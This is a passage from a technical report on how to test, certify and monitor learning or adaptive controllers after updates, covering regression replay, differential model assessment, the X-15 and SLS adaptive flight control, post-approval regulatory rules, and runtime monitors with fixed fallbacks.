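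Comparing a new version with the old one can take far fewer runs on the plant than testing it from scratch. The tester can replay the old version's logged runs to the new one, with the same memory and random seed. As long as the new version gives exactly the same actions, it would have received the same observations, so replay is as good as a closed-loop test. She needs the plant only for runs in which an action differs. If the new version reproduces 3,000 clean runs exactly, they count as clean runs of its own and the limit stays at 0.1%, provided that the developers did not use those runs to prepare the update.

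This method works well for a patch that changes one rule. Retraining a neural network usually changes every acceleration slightly, so the versions differ in every run and the bound is useless. Testers can compare broader types of outcome instead, but this misses changes within a type. *RADE* (2026) notes this limitation in its own measure, the probability that two versions of a language-model system choose different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. For a controller, a tester who counts "braked" as one outcome will not notice that the new version brakes half as hard, and the bound no longer holds.

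Tests of a random controller must also correct for how much its behaviour varies between runs. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) modifies a game-playing agent and counts how many of its moves change. If the agent chooses moves at random, the paper counts the modification as effective only if more moves change than between two runs of the unmodified agent.

An update can do harm without changing the pass rate, since a version that fixes ten failures and causes ten new ones gets the same score. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore compares the verdicts test by test, and treats a new failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. To save time, a tester may repeat only some of the tests. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) adapts seven selection methods from ordinary software testing to AI agents and adds six based on how difficult a task looks. Tests chosen this way may find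 damage quickly but, like any search for failures, they don't give a failure rate.

### Using the old model to choose the questions

Much of a surrogate model may still be right after an update invalidates it. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, use the old model to decide what to ask the changed agent. Their models list, for each action, the facts that must hold before it and the facts it changes. In their example, a rover could collect a rock sample whenever its battery was at least half charged. After an update it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will plan samples it cannot take.

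The method starts with a short record of the updated agent's behaviour, ten actions in the experiments. If the agent did something the old model rules out, the relevant entries in the model are suspect. Lost abilities are harder to notice, because a record of successful actions omits those the agent can no longer perform. The researchers therefore have the agent reach its goals in as few steps as possible. If the old model predicts a shorter route than the agent took, something on that route has probably stopped working, and the first action where the two routes differ becomes suspect.

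The program marks all suspect entries as unknown and asks about them one by one. For the rover, it might ask what happens if the rover tries to take a sample with a half-charged battery. The answer, that it cannot take even the first step, rules out the old entry. The table shows the average number of queries when half of the model's entries had changed, for the same final accuracy:

| Test problem | Entries in the model | Queries using the old model | Queries from scratch | Reduction factor |
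|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316.0 | 5.2 |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115.0 | 4.3 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40.0 | 3.5 |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 3.8 |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 2.3 |

The saving was larger when less had changed, but the method misses any change that does not appear in the initial record. When every entry had changed, the updated models were at least 50% accurate, whereas questioning the agent from scratch always produced a correct model. Nayyar and colleagues do not determine how much change makes it better to start again. They also assume that the agent is deterministic and can answer queries through a simulator, and that the tester can see its full state. The changes were random edits to the models, so they may not resemble the effects of retraining.

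A tester can apply the same idea to a car by comparing recent logs of ordinary driving with the old equation's predictions. If only the settled gaps have changed, she re-estimates η and h and spends little time on k1 and k2. But ordinary driving contains hardly any emergency braking, so she has to probe that again even if the logs look normal.

Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, learn what agents can do when their actions have random results, but they start from scratch instead of from an old model. For state machines, *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning* (2022) reuses the old model if the tester knows when the system changed. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (2023) works without that knowledge because it revises the model whenever new responses contradict old ones.

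### Adaptive flight control

Aircraft engineers have worked since the early 1960s with controllers that change in use. The third X-15, an American rocket plane, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. It raised its gain, the strength of its response to an error, until oscillations suggested that the aircraft was close to instability, and then lowered the gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

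On 15 November 1967, an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. NASA (2015) traces the first fault, which was electrical, to the motor of an experiment on the wing. The motor had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, so engineers had accepted it for all flights, but in the thinner air higher up it produced electrical arcs that disturbed the control systems. The aircraft went into a spin, from which Adams recovered, but the controller then began to oscillate and prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The controller had a good record, but its earlier flights had never put it in this state. A mathematical analysis for this type of oscillation explained the behaviour, and Jeb Orr, who worked on the analysis, said that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the problem.

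NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis moon missions, uses a much more limited form of adaptation. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes a fixed controller and an adaptive part that multiplies the controller's commands by a number. This multiplier rises if the rocket responds sluggishly, falls if the commands contain fast oscillations, and otherwise returns to 1. It has fixed limits, 0.5 and 2 in an early version, and engineers can switch the adaptive part off.

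The limits make testing far easier. Engineers could check the rocket's stability with the multiplier held at each limit, then separately analyse whether moving between the limits could cause instability. Because the fixed controller coped with all the expected variation, the standard simulations barely exercised the adaptive part. The team added extreme cases designed to break it, and flew 95 trajectories with an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion.

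On the first launch, in November 2022, the multiplier mostly stayed within 10% of 1. The flight therefore supports the claim that the adaptive part does no harm in normal conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether that part would rescue a rocket in trouble. Testing and verification had taken about nine years. The approach would be hard to apply to a neural network that adjusts all its weights, because limiting individual weights does not set simple limits on the network's behaviour.

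### What regulators allow after approval

Most rules depend on somebody being able to identify the approved version. The FDA, the American drug and device regulator, has the most developed exception. Its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, lets the maker of a medical device describe future changes to its AI software in the original application. The plan must set out each type of change, the risks and the tests a new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, and some may be automatic. A change outside the plan may need fresh approval.

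The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Act also requires providers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from.

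The European aviation regulator EASA published a proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's first guidance on machine learning, in 2021, covered only models that were frozen at approval.

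In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 156 requires car manufacturers to track software versions and check whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, they must involve the approval authority before releasing the update. This process suits updates that go to every car better than it suits a controller that learns separately in each one, because two cars with the same version number could behave differently. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and don't need approval before sale.

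### Locking the controller or monitoring it

The argument for locking a controller before certification is that the evidence then still applies to the product. Civil aviation certification expects engineers to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before it operates, according to a study of adaptive and intelligent software by the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT. When Jacklin wrote in 2008, the American aviation regulator had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. Engineers instead used gain scheduling, in which the aircraft switches between stored settings according to its speed, altitude and configuration. They can test each setting as a fixed controller.

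Locking also has a drawback, because the world around the controller keeps changing. Brakes wear, and other drivers change their habits. Jacklin points out that nobody can store a setting for every kind of damage to an aircraft. VanZwieten and colleagues cite a review of launch failures from 1990 to 2002, which concluded that better guidance and control might have mitigated 41% of the failures that began in other parts of the vehicle. This can't be confirmed, because nobody can rerun those launches.

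The alternative is to let the controller learn and monitor it in service. A runtime monitor is a separate, usually simple program that checks each situation or action and hands control to a fixed fallback when a limit is reached. Suppose a car approaches a leader that holds its speed, the fallback needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², and the gap must never fall below 2 m. At a closing speed of c, the monitor has to act when the gap reaches:

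2 + 0.5·c + c²/(2 × 6)

At 10 m/s, this is 15.3 m. If the monitor, the fallback and the radar all work, the car meets the requirement whatever the learned controller does, so the tester can concentrate on these fixed parts. She still has to allow for a leader that brakes, which increases the required gap. The monitor also depends on accurate sensor readings. In the attacks on openpilot, emergency braking prevented few accidents when it used the same false gap as the controller.

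Monitoring without a fallback is much weaker, because it detects a dangerous change only after failures have occurred. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 1 to 5 in 1,000 runs, and the operator investigates if there are at least four failures in 1,000 runs. This rule has a 2% chance of a false alarm per 1,000 runs. It detects the worse version 73% of the time, after an average of five failures. Tracking the smallest gap in each run would probably give an earlier warning, since gaps usually shrink in many runs before any run ends in a collision.

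A maker can combine the two approaches by collecting experience in service, training a new version elsewhere, comparing it with the old one and releasing it only if it passes. Each car then runs a frozen controller between releases, with a monitor for the cases that testing missed. The drawback is that a car with worn brakes has to wait for the next release before its controller can allow for the wear. If that delay is unacceptable, the maker can let a few quantities adapt within fixed limits, as NASA did, and test the controller throughout that range.
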